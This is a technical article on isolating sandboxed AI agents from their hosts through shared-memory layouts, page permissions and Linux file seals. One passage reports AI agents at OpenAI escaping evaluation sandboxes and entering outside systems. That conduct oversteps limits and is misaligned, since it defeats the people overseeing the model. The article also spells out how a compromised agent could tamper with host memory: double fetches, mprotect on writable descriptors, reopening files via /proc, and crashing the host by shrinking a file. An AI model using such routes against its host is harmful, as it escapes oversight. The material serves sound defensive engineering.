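# Shared memory between a sandboxed AI agent and its host: restricting who can write and reading safely

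## What an agent and its host share, and what the agent could change

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and runs tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. The model often writes and runs its own code. Operators can limit the damage from bad code by running it in a sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and memory the code can reach. The host, the software outside the sandbox, still has to hand over the task and collect the result. It commonly does both through shared memory, which both sides can read or write directly. Shared memory is fast, but it lets one side change bytes while the other is using them.

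The benchmark in Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) is a typical exchange. The task is to add up every user's orders, for eight users with a handful of orders each. The model writes one short Python program, and the framework runs it in a micro-VM, a very small virtual machine that exists only for that call. When the program needs a list of orders or a tax rate, it sends a tool name and arguments to software outside the sandbox, which runs the tool and sends back the answer. When the program finishes, the framework reads its single result and returns it to the model. Microsoft's sample run took 13.23 seconds this way, compared with 27.81 seconds when the model called the same tools one at a time, so developers have a practical reason to let model-written code do more work per call.

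The micro-VMs run on Hyperlight, an open-source runtime. According to Hyperlight's *Security*, a documentation page last updated in March 2025, everything that passes between the host and the sandboxed program goes through one shared memory buffer. The order-total task is therefore a series of writes and reads. The host writes the task, and the program writes a request for a tool. The host reads the request, acts on it and writes an answer, and these requests and answers continue until the final result. The tools run outside the sandbox with whatever access the surrounding application has, including credentials and internal services. The sandboxed program can trigger them by writing a few bytes, and Hyperlight's developers think this callback mechanism is probably their project's largest attack surface.

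The *agent* here is the model's program, its tools inside the sandbox and the code it runs. The *host* is the more privileged software that starts the agent, serves its requests and reads its output. (Microsoft uses "agent" for the framework outside the sandbox, which is a host by this definition.) The host can also be a separate supervising virtual machine, as in *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026). The *shared region* is the stretch of physical memory that the agent and host can both access.

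### Pages, mappings and permissions

Processors apply memory permissions to whole *pages*, and on most systems the smallest page is 4,096 bytes. A program uses only virtual addresses, which the processor translates to physical addresses using a page table. Each entry in that table is a *mapping*, which makes one physical page visible at one place in the program's memory and carries permission bits for reading, writing and executing. If the program attempts an access that the bits do not allow, the processor raises a fault before any byte changes.

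The permission sits in the mapping and not in the physical page, so two mappings of the same page can differ. Suppose the host puts the task in physical page 0x81234:

| Whose mapping | Virtual page | Physical page | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 0x7f0000009 | 0x81234 | yes | yes |
| Agent | 0x40000 | 0x81234 | yes | no |

The lowest 12 bits of an address give the position inside the page, since a page has 2¹², or 4,096, bytes. Byte 0x123 of the task is therefore at address 0x7f0000009123 for the host and 0x40000123 for the agent, and both addresses map to the same physical byte, 0x81234123. The agent can read a new value the host stores there, but it gets a fault if it tries to store one itself.

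Operating systems routinely share memory this way. Linux keeps time data in a page that ordinary programs can read without calling the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. *NACRE* (2026), a design for protecting containers from the operating system beneath them, keeps this arrangement. Firmware fixes the program's mapping of the page as read-only and non-executable, while Linux updates the time through its own mapping.

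The protection is only as good as the lock on the page table. For an ordinary process the kernel holds the table, and the process cannot edit it. A virtual machine has a kernel of its own, which edits its own page tables freely, so the hardware adds another layer. The *second-stage page table* belongs to the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or to firmware. The virtual machine's table turns a program's address into what the virtual machine takes to be a physical address; the second-stage table turns that into a real physical page, with its own permission bits. A write succeeds only if both tables allow it:

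write allowed = (write bit in the virtual machine's table) AND (write bit in the second-stage table)

An agent that has taken over its virtual machine's kernel can change the first bit but not the second. Some hardware extends this one-way control to privilege levels inside a single virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for shielding virtual machines from the computer that runs them, software can lower the page permissions of less privileged levels but can never raise its own.

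The same physical page can be mapped at several addresses, each with its own permissions. If one writable mapping is left on the agent's side by mistake, the agent can change the page even though its other mappings are read-only.

### What the agent may control

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do. In the threat model for shared memory, the agent may control every program in its sandbox, including the sandbox's kernel if there is one. It can execute any instruction there, write any value at any time to any page it has permission to write, and ignore any convention about whose turn it is to use the memory. The agent does not initially control the hardware, the second-stage page table, or the host's code and private memory, and the design must prevent it from gaining control of them.

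For data exchange, Abdollahi and colleagues assume an adversary that can modify the drivers in the agent's virtual machine, fabricate requests, and manipulate shared buffers and notifications. They also distrust the operating system of the underlying machine, a stricter assumption than most agent sandboxes make. In *SideKernel*, a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, Prasakis (2026) lists hostile instructions hidden in outside text and the model's own dangerous mistakes as possible causes of such behavior, and treats the agent as fully privileged inside the sandbox whatever the cause.

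A container shares the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for an escape, and recommends stronger isolation for agents that run generated code. Permissions that the shared kernel enforces hold against an agent that controls every process in the container, but not against one that has taken over the kernel. Covering the full threat model therefore requires a boundary below the sandbox's kernel, in practice usually a virtual machine.

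Other software faces the same problems. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the language model to an untrusted user and the software that runs its tools to a kernel. They tested four open-source agents in the style of OpenClaw, a popular assistant that runs on its user's own machine, and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. An attacker who subverts the input processing in such a design therefore has the same privileges as the access check. Browser engineers take a similar view of shared memory. Tucci's *Shared memory internals in Chrome* (2017), written for fellow developers, explains that the parts of Chrome that use shared memory assume that the renderer, the sandboxed process that handles web pages, may come under an attacker's control at any time. Tucci added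 that Chrome discourages shared memory as a first choice because it is so hard to get right.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 gave designers a concrete reason to make the same assumption about AI agents. OpenAI acknowledged that in July, models running with reduced safeguards in its cybersecurity evaluations gained internet access and entered outside systems. The company had failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI then upgraded its security, but agents escaped again in September and the company paused training a second time, Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

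Assuming that the agent is untrustworthy is surely too pessimistic for most runs of most agents, but for shared memory, acting on that assumption takes only a few permission bits and some copying. A host that does this does not need to judge whether a given agent is trustworthy.

### Three kinds of shared data

What the agent could change depends on who has to write the data. In the order-total task the sorting looks like this:

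| Data | Example | Can the agent's mapping be read-only? | What remains for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host writes, agent reads | the task, a tax rate | yes | keep every agent mapping of the page read-only |
| Agent writes, host reads | a tool request, the final total | no | copy or freeze the data, then check it |
| Counters and lengths that coordinate the two | the size of the result | only for fields that the host writes | treat the agent's fields as agent-written data |

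In its version 0.15.0 source code, Hyperlight's host library reserves an input area and an output area next to each other in the sandbox's memory. A separate structure records a size and a pointer for each area. The library also reserves the first eight bytes of each area for another pointer, which marks a position in the data.

A read-only mapping prevents any instruction the agent executes from changing the host's data. The agent can copy the task into its own memory and alter the copy, but the original stays the same, so the host can reread it without rechecking it. *ROLoad-PMP* (2026), a proposal for hardening kernels and firmware, uses read-only pages in this way as tamper-proof storage for allowlists, the values that a sensitive operation may accept.

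No such setting exists for the agent's own output, because the agent must be able to write to the result page to deliver a result. But if the page stays writable, the agent can rewrite the result after the host has looked at it. To prevent this, the host can make a *private copy* in memory that the agent cannot reach, or freeze the page by withdrawing the agent's write permission before reading. The host must then check the data, because the agent may have written something false before the host copied or froze it.

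Browsers and hypervisors both face this problem, and they usually handle it by copying the shared data. *Secure Coding Practices* for QEMU, a widely used machine emulator, requires code serving a virtual machine to copy structures out of that machine's memory and work only on the copy. A virtual machine with several processors can modify its memory while the host's code is running. This allows a double fetch, in which the host reads a value twice and the agent changes it between the reads. Microsoft similarly advises that Windows enclaves, which are protected areas inside an ordinary process, copy a structure from the surrounding process before validating its fields.

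According to Hyperlight's documentation, a compromised guest can write arbitrary data into the shared buffer, so the host must reject anything that does not match a strictly typed format. This check stops malformed messages, but not a well-formed message with a false number in it. Memory permissions cannot prevent an agent from reporting the wrong order total either. The host can still ensure that it uses the same number it checked, and that a bad value does not corrupt the host itself.

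Counters and lengths deserve the most suspicion per byte because the host computes addresses from them. Suppose the agent's result starts at the beginning of a 4,096-byte page and its length field contains 2,000,000. A host that copies that many bytes reads 1,995,904 bytes past the end of the page, into memory that may hold anything. Virtio, the standard that connects virtual machines to virtual disks and network cards, has many such fields. Each request comes with a *descriptor*, a small record that gives a buffer's address, its length and whether the serving side reads or writes it. The virtual machine's driver usually writes these records, so in an agent's sandbox all of them are agent-written data.

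Coordination fields should therefore be sorted like everything else, by who writes each one. Chromium's *Security Tips for IPC*, older guidance on communication between the browser's processes, recommends that the privileged side set sizes and addresses, and cautions developers about trusting a stored size for a shared mapping. A field that only the host needs to set can go on a page the agent cannot write to, or stay out of the shared region.

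### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers distinguish three properties of a shared region. *Integrity* means that the agent cannot alter data without permission, *confidentiality* means that it cannot read data without permission, and *availability* means that it cannot stall or crash the host. Restricting who can write mainly protects integrity.

Preventing a process from reading memory does not prevent it from writing there, and the reverse is also true. *Space-Control* (2026), a design for memory that several computers share, encrypts the local pages of trusted processes so that a malicious process can't read them, but that process could still overwrite the encrypted bytes. A read-only mapping stops the agent from changing a page but lets it read the whole page, including anything the host left there by accident. If a task takes up 300 bytes of a 4,096-byte page,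 the agent can also read the other 3,796, so the host should clear them before sharing the page.

Permissions do even less to protect availability. An agent can keep a host with no timeout waiting indefinitely by never marking its result as finished, which requires no forbidden write. Validation can also threaten availability if bad input makes it crash the host. Under Chromium's guidance, the privileged browser process should ignore bad input or terminate the sender rather than crash, because a malicious renderer could otherwise bring down the browser at will. QEMU's security requirements add that a virtual machine must be unable to exceed its limits on processor time, memory, disk and network. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude denial of service from their guarantees. A host that controls the sandbox's lifetime can deal with most stalls, if crudely, by setting a deadline and ending the agent's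 run when it passes.

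## Deciding what to share and giving each page one writer

A host often doesn't need a shared region. It can receive the agent's messages through a pipe or a socket, where the operating system carries the bytes between them, or read files from a directory that both can open. The choice affects how much data the host copies, how much of its code the agent can attack, and how hard that code is to review.

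### What each channel costs

When the agent sends a message through a pipe, the kernel copies it twice, first into its own buffer and then into the host's memory. The second copy is private to the host, so the agent cannot change a message once the host has received it. With a shared region, the agent writes the message in place and the host makes the private copy, so the message is copied only once. The host could avoid that copy too by working directly on the shared bytes, but the agent could then change them while the host was using them.

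Sharing memory instead of copying saves very little time for small messages. At an assumed copy speed of 10 gigabytes per second, copying 4,096 bytes takes about 0.4 microseconds, while the order-total run took 13.23 seconds. An uncompressed screen image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is about 8.3 megabytes and takes about 0.8 milliseconds to copy. Copying 30 of those every second would occupy about 2.5% of one processor core.

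Switching between the virtual machine and the host also adds overhead. In a simple request described in a message on LKML, the Linux kernel developers' mailing list, the guest writes its parameters to memory and signals the host. The hypervisor stops the guest and returns control to a host process, which does the work and stores a response. The hypervisor then restarts the guest, which reads the response. With a virtual network card, the guest can avoid the full stop by leaving a packet in a ring, signaling the host and continuing to run while a host thread collects the packet.

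This is the main performance argument for shared memory. *Virtio on Linux*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says shared memory makes virtio devices efficient. But most of the gain disappears if the guest has to wait for an answer, as the order-total program does because it cannot compute a total before the list of orders arrives. An agent that sends log lines or screen images without waiting for replies gains more.

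| Channel | Copies before the host can safely check a message | Host code the agent can attack | What a reviewer has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe or socket | at least two | the code that receives and parses messages | the receiving function and the parser |
| Shared directory | at least one for each file the host reads | the file server, and every host program that later opens the files | path checks, mount settings, and what those programs do with the files |
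| Shared region | one | the parser, and all code that touches the region | page permissions, and every place where the host reads the region |

A shared directory is the most familiar of these to users, but it requires a lot of code. Capsem's *Virtualization Security* describes the checks in one virtual-machine sandbox that uses VirtioFS, the virtio device for sharing directories. The host's file server checks every file name the guest sends. It rejects names such as "..", follows any symbolic link, and confirms that the result is inside the shared directory. It also limits each read to 1 megabyte, since a guest might ask for 4 gigabytes, and allows at most 4,096 open files.

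Capsem's server has a short gap between checking a path and using it. Its developers accept this because they think only another process on the host could exploit it. That seems right as long as a single worker thread handles the guest's requests one at a time, as Capsem's does. With two threads, the agent could have one replace a directory with a symbolic link after the other had checked the path but before it used it.

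Some shared directories are also shared memory. ArcBox, another program that runs virtual machines, reserves a 128-megabyte window of the guest's address space for each shared directory and maps host files into it, according to its source code (*arcbox-vmm 0.4.9*, Docs.rs). In a writable directory, the guest's writes go directly to the host's file. A host program that maps such a file and parses it in place is exposed to double fetches, as it would be with any other shared region.

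### What current agent sandboxes share

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in its own micro-VM, where the agent has administrator rights. Docker's statement that the sandbox shares no memory with the host should be read narrowly. A typical cloud host keeps its access to the memory it gives a guest, as Corbet (2025) explained in a report from a Linux developers' summit. Virtual machines that use virtio devices also pass device data through memory that both sides can reach, which the hypervisor's device code handles. Users of such a sandbox avoid a shared region that their own programs would have to read safely.

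Docker's users mostly exchange files instead, and Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three arrangements. A mountless sandbox receives no project directory from the host. A direct mount gives the agent read-write access to the user's project, so its changes appear on the host immediately. In clone mode, the agent has read-only access to the host's repository and works on a private clone inside the virtual machine. The user then fetches the changes with Git and decides whether to merge them.

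A direct mount lets the agent write files that the host will later execute. Git hooks, for example, are scripts that run when a developer commits or pushes code, and `git diff` does not show changes to them. Docker advises users to review files from the sandbox as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger. The agent can also modify a file outside the project if the project contains a hard link to it, meaning a second name for the same file. Similarly, a memory page with a read-only mapping can still be modified through a forgotten writable one.

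Clone mode applies the one-writer idea to files. Only the host writes to its repository and only the agent writes to its clone, so Git commands on the two sides cannot interfere. This protects integrity but not confidentiality, because the agent can still read everything in the mounted repository, including untracked files that may contain passwords.

SideKernel instead uses VirtioFS to share the user's current directory in both directions. Prasakis accepts the risk that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that directory. The shared directory is one of the two main parts of what Prasakis calls the southbound channel, the path from the sandbox to the host. The other is a small program inside the virtual machine that communicates with the host over virtual sockets. Prasakis treats the threat on this channel as running one way, from the sandbox toward the host. Before the virtual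 machine starts, SideKernel also copies in the user's plugins and other extensions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. While it runs, the agent can request files from elsewhere on the Mac, and the user must approve each request on the host.

Prasakis chose to share the directory automatically because coding agents already have this access when they run without a sandbox, so users expect it. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users in his informal survey, seven complained that sharing files was hard or slow. This design protects the rest of the computer better than it protects the project, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review. Prasakis also found that in all five sandboxes he managed to test, editing a shared file on the host did not trigger a change notification inside the sandbox. A host that uses files as a message queue would therefore need another way to signal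 the agent.

Pipes suit tasks that developers can divide into stages. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox in which one stage might read private data without network access, while another calls an outside service and receives only what arrives through an explicit pipe. Sandlock can also hold back a stage's file changes until the host commits or discards them, so the host can inspect them first. Like a container, though, it relies on the host's kernel.

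### When to allow a shared region

The objection to general shared-memory input and output is largely that it is hard to review. Hyperlight uses a shared buffer but limits the traffic to calls with typed arguments. It requires developers to continuously fuzz every host function that handles guest data, which means testing it with automatically generated inputs. Each function should handle at least 500 million of these inputs without crashing. The host must verify a message before decoding it. It also must not work on a message from several threads, because Hyperlight's message format lets programs read fields in place without unpacking them first.

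Developers can follow rules like these when only a short list of functions reads the shared memory. If any host code could read any byte of a general region, nobody could list those functions. *Controlled, Auditable Inter-VM Communication*, from the Ghaf platform, which divides a computer's tasks among virtual machines, similarly recommends giving each channel a specific use so that reviewers can examine each interface.

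Microsoft acknowledges that a channel as narrow as Hyperlight's, which allows only explicit function calls, limits which applications can run in the sandbox. Its researchers designed Nanvix, a small operating system that works with Hyperlight and provides more than 150 standard system calls, partly to fill that gap. Narrow channels are also awkward for bulk data. A developer who sends large images through a message format built for short calls will soon want to pass a pointer instead.

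A socket is the better default for most agents, since tool requests are small and the agent usually waits for the answers. A shared region is worth adding once measurements show that copying or switching takes a significant share of the running time. Even then, the region can be limited to bulk data, in a fixed layout small enough to review in full.

### One writer for every page

The host should choose the layout and keep the page numbers in its own code, where the agent cannot alter them. A Hyperlight guest, for example, can access only memory that the host creates and maps, and it cannot request more. QNX, which makes an operating system and hypervisor for embedded devices, lets administrators restrict a guest to shared regions that match a pattern. According to QNX's *Hypervisor security*, the guest has no information about regions that the configuration does not expose.

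The designer can then sort the data in four steps:

1. List every field that either side will put in the region, including lengths, flags and counters.
2. Write down the field's only writer and all its readers. If both sides need to write a field, split it into two fields.
3. Remove any field that only the host uses, and keep it in the host's private memory.
4. Put two fields on the same page only if they have the same writer.

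A status field is a common candidate for splitting. If the host sets it to "ready" and the agent later sets it to "done", the designer can replace it with a "ready" field that only the host writes and a "done" field that only the agent writes, each on its own page. Both sides read both fields.

A second agent counts as a separate writer because its changes can affect other agents. For example, Docker offers an optional store of shared skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents reuse. If one sandbox can write to the store, it can change a script that an agent in a second sandbox later runs, even if the second sandbox has only read access. Docker says this puts the participating sandboxes inside the same trust boundary. Its documentation gives both read-only and read-write as the store's default, so an operator should set the mode explicitly.

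Separate host processes do not always need separate rows in the list. QEMU treats itself and the helper processes that share its memory as having no security boundary between them. The list can count such helpers as part of the host, but the designer still needs to know which of them can write to which pages.

The fourth step matters because permissions apply to whole pages. Suppose byte 0 of a page holds a flag that the host sets when the user approves a tool call, and bytes 8 to 15 hold the length of the agent's request. The agent needs write permission to store the length, but that permission covers all 4,096 bytes of the page, so the agent can also set the approval flag. If the host removes write permission, the flag is safe, but the agent gets a fault when it tries to store the length. No permission setting works for both fields, even if they are at opposite ends of the page.

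The flag belongs in the host's private memory, or on a host-written page if the agent needs to read it.

According to Docs.rs' *Crate vhost*, the first generation of virtio queues used three separate ring structures, each with a single producer and a single consumer. According to *Packed Virtqueues*, the newer packed layout puts up to 32,768 entries in memory that both the host and guest write. Docs.rs lists better use of the processor's memory cache and easier implementation in hardware as reasons to prefer the packed layout. In an agent sandbox, however, page permissions cannot protect the host's entries in this layout from the agent.

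The older layout does not provide that protection automatically. The guest's driver normally allocates the memory for virtqueues, so the guest can write to every part of them, including the parts that only the host is supposed to write. The host must then treat the whole queue as agent-written data. A footnote in OASIS's *Virtual I/O Device (VIRTIO) Version 1.0* states that communication with untrusted parties requires copying. Assigning one writer to each page restricts who can write only when page permissions enforce it.

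### A layout with 14 pages

The order-total task needs room for the task, the host's answers to tool calls, and the agent's requests and final total. The agent's messages go into eight slots, which it fills in turn and reuses as a ring. Sorting the fields by writer gives this list:

| Field | Only writer | Reader | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text and answers to tool calls | host | agent | task pages |
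| Tool requests and the final total | agent | host | result slots |
| Length of each request or result | agent | host | first 8 bytes of the same slot |
| Number of messages the host has finished reading | host | agent | host's counter page |
| Number of messages the agent has written | agent | host | agent's counter page |
| Approval of a tool call | host | host | private memory |

Each slot has 8 bytes for the length and 4,088 for the message. The agent writes both, so they can share a page. The two counters need separate pages because the agent writes one and the host writes the other. The agent compares the counters to see whether a slot is free. The host first checks that the agent's counter is plausible, then compares the two to see whether a message is waiting.

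The layout has 4 task pages, 1 page for the host's counter, 8 result slots of one page each, and 1 page for the agent's counter. That makes 14 pages, or 14 × 4,096 = 57,344 bytes:

| Pages | Byte offsets | Contents | Agent's permissions | Host's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0–16,383 | task and answers | read | read and write |
| 4 | 16,384–20,479 | host's counter | read | read and write |
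| 5–12 | 20,480–53,247 | eight result slots | read and write | read |
| 13 | 53,248–57,343 | agent's counter | read and write | read |

Neither side may execute code from any of these pages. The host-written pages come first, so the region divides into 20,480 bytes that only the host writes and 36,864 bytes that only the agent writes. The host can set permissions on these two contiguous blocks or create each block as a separate memory object.

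The host's counter has its own page, although the one-writer rule would allow it to share a page with the task, since the host writes both. The separate page lets the host remove its own write permission from the task pages when it has nothing more to add, and still update the counter. The agent's counter also has its own page, so that the agent can still report new messages in the other slots when the host freezes one to read it.

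Making the host's mapping of the agent's nine pages read-only guards against mistakes in the host's own code. If the host found a length of 2,000,000 in a slot and corrected it to 4,088 in place, the agent could change it back before the host used it. With a read-only mapping, the attempted correction causes a fault the first time a developer tests that path, and the developer learns to correct a private copy instead. The mapping also stops the host from using a slot as scratch space and leaving private data there for the agent to read. It does not restrain a compromised host, which can change its own mappings.

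Before the agent starts, the host needs to clear all 14 pages, write the task, and then give up its write permission on pages 5 to 13. Each agent gets its own region, so ten agents need 573,440 bytes.

Before using the layout, the host should get the actual page size from the operating system. Macs with Apple processors use pages of 16,384 bytes. On such a machine, bytes 16,384 to 32,767 of this region would form a single page containing the host's counter and the first three result slots, so the agent could overwrite the counter. The host has to give each of the 14 entries its own 16,384-byte page, which increases the region to 229,376 bytes.

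## Blocking writes between processes on one operating system

The host and the agent are often two processes under the same kernel, as in a container or in Sandlock. The agent cannot edit its own page table, but it can request a change to the table's permissions from the kernel. Whether the kernel allows the change depends on how the host shared the memory.

### Why a read-only mapping is not enough

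A Linux process usually gets shared memory through a *file descriptor*, the number by which it refers to an open file. Each file descriptor has an access mode, such as read-only or read-write. To map the file, the process passes the file descriptor and the permissions it wants to the system call `mmap`. According to *android*, the message attached to a change in the Chromium browser's code, `mmap` uses the access mode to decide whether to allow a writable mapping, so a request for one fails if the file descriptor is read-only.

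Suppose the host gives the agent a read-write file descriptor, and the sandbox's start-up code maps the task pages read-only before the model's program runs. An accidental write to the task then causes a fault, but the agent can still write to it deliberately. It can call `mprotect`, which changes the permissions of an existing mapping, and the kernel will add write access because the pages were mapped from a read-write descriptor. The agent can also create a second, writable mapping of the same pages.

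Closing the file descriptor after mapping the pages stops the agent from using it to create a second mapping, but the agent can still call `mprotect` on the first. Linux keeps a flag on each mapping, VM_MAYWRITE, that determines whether the mapping can ever become writable, according to a kernel patch archived by Linaro. The kernel sets or clears the flag when it creates the mapping, and `mprotect` checks it on later calls. The host has to make sure that the agent's mapping starts with the flag clear.

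The host can stop the agent from writing by giving it a read-only file descriptor, but it can't make one by duplicating its own read-write descriptor, because the duplicate has the same access mode. The older code in Chromium's *platform shared memory region posix* (2018) opened a temporary file twice, once for reading and writing and once for reading only. It checked that both descriptors referred to the same file, and deleted the file's name so that no other process could open it.

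On Linux, Firefox 147 uses `/proc/self/fd`, a directory that lists a process's own open files, to share memory read-only. In Mozilla's *SharedMemoryPlatform_posix.cpp*, the browser's main process reopens the listed file in read-only mode and shares the new file descriptor. A process that receives a read-only descriptor could use the same directory to reopen the file for writing, so Firefox blocks its sandboxed processes from `/proc`. Agents that run ordinary development tools often need `/proc`, so their hosts need a write restriction on the file itself.

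### Memory files and seals

Linux 3.17 introduced such a restriction in the form of file seals. The system call `memfd_create` makes a *memory file*, which exists only in RAM and disappears when nothing refers to it, according to the Linux manual's *memfd_create(2)*. The call returns a read-write file descriptor. If the caller passes the flag `MFD_ALLOW_SEALING`, processes can place seals on the file. Without the flag, the file starts with a seal that prevents any more from being added.

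Seals belong to the file's *inode*, the kernel's own record of the file, so they apply to every file descriptor for it in every process. No process can remove them. The Linux manual's *F_GET_SEALS(2const)* describes these five:

| Seal | Since Linux | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `F_SEAL_WRITE` | 3.17 | nobody can change the contents |
| `F_SEAL_FUTURE_WRITE` | 5.1 | nobody can create a new writable mapping or call `write`, but existing writable mappings keep working |
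| `F_SEAL_SHRINK` | 3.17 | nobody can reduce the size |
| `F_SEAL_GROW` | 3.17 | nobody can increase the size |
| `F_SEAL_SEAL` | 3.17 | nobody can add another seal |

A file with only the write seal can still shrink or grow, so programs normally combine it with the size seals.

The kernel refuses to add the write seal while any process has a writable shared mapping of the file. It can check the seals on each call to `write`, but not on a store through a mapping, because the processor checks only the page table. If the kernel accepted the seal anyway, a process with an old writable mapping could keep changing the supposedly fixed contents. Linux therefore counts the mappings that could be used to write to the file, and returns the error `EBUSY` if there are any. A process can add the future-write seal even while such mappings exist.

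Before Linux 6.7, even a read-only shared mapping could block the write seal, according to an answer reposted in coderapp's *Why can't I create read-only, shared mappings after setting F_SEAL_WRITE?* Once the seal was on, these older kernels also refused to create new read-only shared mappings. In the bug report *Creating shared read-only map is denied after add write seal*, a developer suggested the future-write seal as an alternative and noted that private mappings of a write-sealed file still use the same memory. A host that supports older kernels can therefore map a sealed file privately without making a second copy in memory.

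### Sending data from the host to the agent

The host updates pages 0 to 4 of the 14-page layout throughout the run, so it needs the future-write seal, which leaves its own mapping writable. The order is:

1. Create a memory file with `memfd_create`, with sealing allowed. Set the close-on-exec flag too, so that programs the host launches do not inherit the file descriptor.
2. Set the size to 20,480 bytes with `ftruncate`. The new pages contain only zeros, so the host has no old data to clear.
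3. Map the five pages in the host with read and write permission, and write the task.
4. Add the future-write, shrink and grow seals together with `F_SEAL_SEAL`, and stop if the call fails.
5. Send a file descriptor to the agent over a UNIX socket, a local connection that can carry file descriptors. The agent then maps the file read-only.

If the host added the seals before step 3, the kernel would refuse the host's own writable mapping, and the developer would notice at once. Sending the file descriptor too early is harder to notice. The agent could create a writable mapping before the seal, and that mapping would keep working afterwards. Even a read-only mapping created before the seal could later be made writable with `mprotect` if it came from a read-write file descriptor, because its VM_MAYWRITE flag would still be set. Once the future-write seal is on, the kernel clears that flag on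 every new read-only mapping, so `mprotect` can't add write access to it.

Starting the agent at the wrong moment has a similar effect. The system call `fork` creates a process by copying the caller, including its writable mappings. If the host forks after step 3 and runs the agent's code directly in the copy, the agent inherits a writable mapping of the task. Launching the agent as a new program with `execve` discards the inherited mappings. A host that does not use `execve` should fork the agent before step 1.

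Firefox uses the same four seals, but Mozilla's developers regard them as a second line of defense behind the read-only file descriptor. Kernels older than 5.1 lack the seal against future writes, so Firefox applies the other three there, and only the read-only file descriptor and the block on `/proc` prevent writes. On a current kernel, an agent's host can reasonably use the seal against future writes as its first defense, because it still works if the agent reopens the file through `/proc`. Sending a read-only file descriptor as well takes only one extra call.

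For data that never changes after the agent starts, such as a dictionary or a set of instructions, the host can fill the file, unmap it and add the full write seal. Firefox has a similar helper for fixed data, which it uses to fill a region, remap it read-only and share a read-only file descriptor with other processes.

Seals restrict access to one file but don't protect the host process as a whole. According to the Linux manual, processes with the same user ID naturally trust each other, so sealing would normally be unnecessary between them. Linux often lets a process attach as a debugger to another process of the same user and write to its memory. Seals are therefore of little use unless the agent has its own user ID or sandbox rules that block debugging.

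These five seals don't prevent a process from executing code in the shared pages either. When Chromium's developers wrote a test that tried to map ordinary shared memory as executable, Linux allowed it, and they found no suitable way to stop it. This matters little on the agent's side, because the agent can already execute any code in its own memory. The host only needs to map the shared pages without execute permission.

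### Receiving data from the agent

The agent has to write the data in the other direction, so the host can't seal the pages in advance. For a single large result, such as the 8.3-megabyte screen image, the agent can write first and seal afterwards:

1. The agent creates a memory file, maps it and writes the result.
2. The agent removes its writable mapping and adds the write, shrink and grow seals together with `F_SEAL_SEAL`.
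3. The agent sends the file descriptor to the host.
4. The host asks the kernel for the file's seals and rejects the file unless the write and shrink seals are both present.
5. The host asks the kernel for the file's actual size, compares it with a limit of its own, maps the file read-only and checks the contents.

A compromised agent can skip step 2 and claim to have done it, so the host's safety depends on step 4. Step 4 also has to come before step 5. If the host measured the size first, the agent could then shrink the file and seal it before the host checked the seals. The host would find both seals in place and continue with an outdated size.

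The host can also try to add a missing seal itself. Henningsson's *shmem-ipc*, a Rust library for communication between processes that do not trust each other, checks for the shrink and write seals before mapping a file for reading, and tries to add any that are missing. If adding the write seal succeeds, no process has a writable shared mapping, because the kernel would otherwise have returned `EBUSY`. The host needs a read-write file descriptor to add seals. If adding one fails, the host should reject the result rather than keep retrying, since an agent that keeps a writable mapping can make every attempt to add the write seal fail.

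Sealing freezes the data, so the host can check a sealed image and then use it in place, without a private copy.

Sealing is slower than copying for small messages. The steps above take about 13 system calls across the two processes, including those that unmap and close the file. At an assumed 0.2 microseconds per call, that is 2.6 microseconds, while copying 4,096 bytes takes about 0.4. Copying a screen image takes about 800 microseconds, so sealing can save more time there, although clearing the new file's pages offsets part of the saving.

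Because no process can remove a seal, a write-sealed file can carry only one message. The eight result slots in the 14-page layout are meant for repeated use, so they can't have a write seal. The host can instead create a second memory file of 36,864 bytes for the agent's nine pages and add the shrink seal, the grow seal and `F_SEAL_SEAL`. It then maps the file read-only and sends the agent a read-write file descriptor. Perfetto, a performance-tracing tool, uses the same three seals in its *posix shared memory* code. These seals fix only the file's size, so the host still has to copy each message before checking it.

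Henningsson's library includes a reusable ring of this type. In his benchmark, it carried 64-kilobyte packets about three times as fast as UNIX sockets. But he describes sockets as easier to set up and not that much slower, which supports using them by default for an agent's small tool requests.

### How a shrinking file can crash its reader

Suppose the host has mapped the agent's nine pages, but nobody has added the shrink seal. The agent calls `ftruncate` and reduces the file from 36,864 bytes to 4,096. The host's mapping still covers nine pages of addresses, but the last eight no longer have memory behind them. When the host next reads the agent's counter, at offset 32,768, the kernel sends the host a SIGBUS signal, which ends a process by default.

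A bounds check doesn't prevent this, because offset 32,768 lies inside the size the two sides agreed on. The host could catch the signal and recover, but signal handlers that do this are hard to write correctly, especially in a program with many threads. With the shrink seal, `ftruncate` fails, so the host needs no handler for this case. Growing the file doesn't endanger a reader, but without the grow seal the agent can make the file take up more memory than the host intended.

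The shrink seal stops a file from getting smaller, but the host still has to check how large the file is. A missing check caused a bug in Wayland, the protocol that most current Linux desktops use to display windows. A Wayland server reads images from memory that its clients share with it. Its code skipped the SIGBUS handler when a client's file had the shrink seal, but a client could state a larger size than the file had, and the server would then read past the end and crash. McIntosh, in *wayland-shm*, fixed this by comparing the stated size with the file's size as reported by the kernel.

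### Chromium's region types

Programmers can lose track of which file descriptors are writable as they pass them around a large program. Chromium (2018) reduces this risk by giving shared memory one of three types, each with its own rules:

| Type | Mappings it can create | Can a process duplicate it? | Can it change type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only region | read-only | yes | no |
| Writable region | writable | no | yes, to read-only or unsafe |
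| Unsafe region | writable | yes | no |

In Chromium, the creator of a read-only region also receives one writable mapping so that it can fill the region. The host needs this arrangement for pages 0 to 4.

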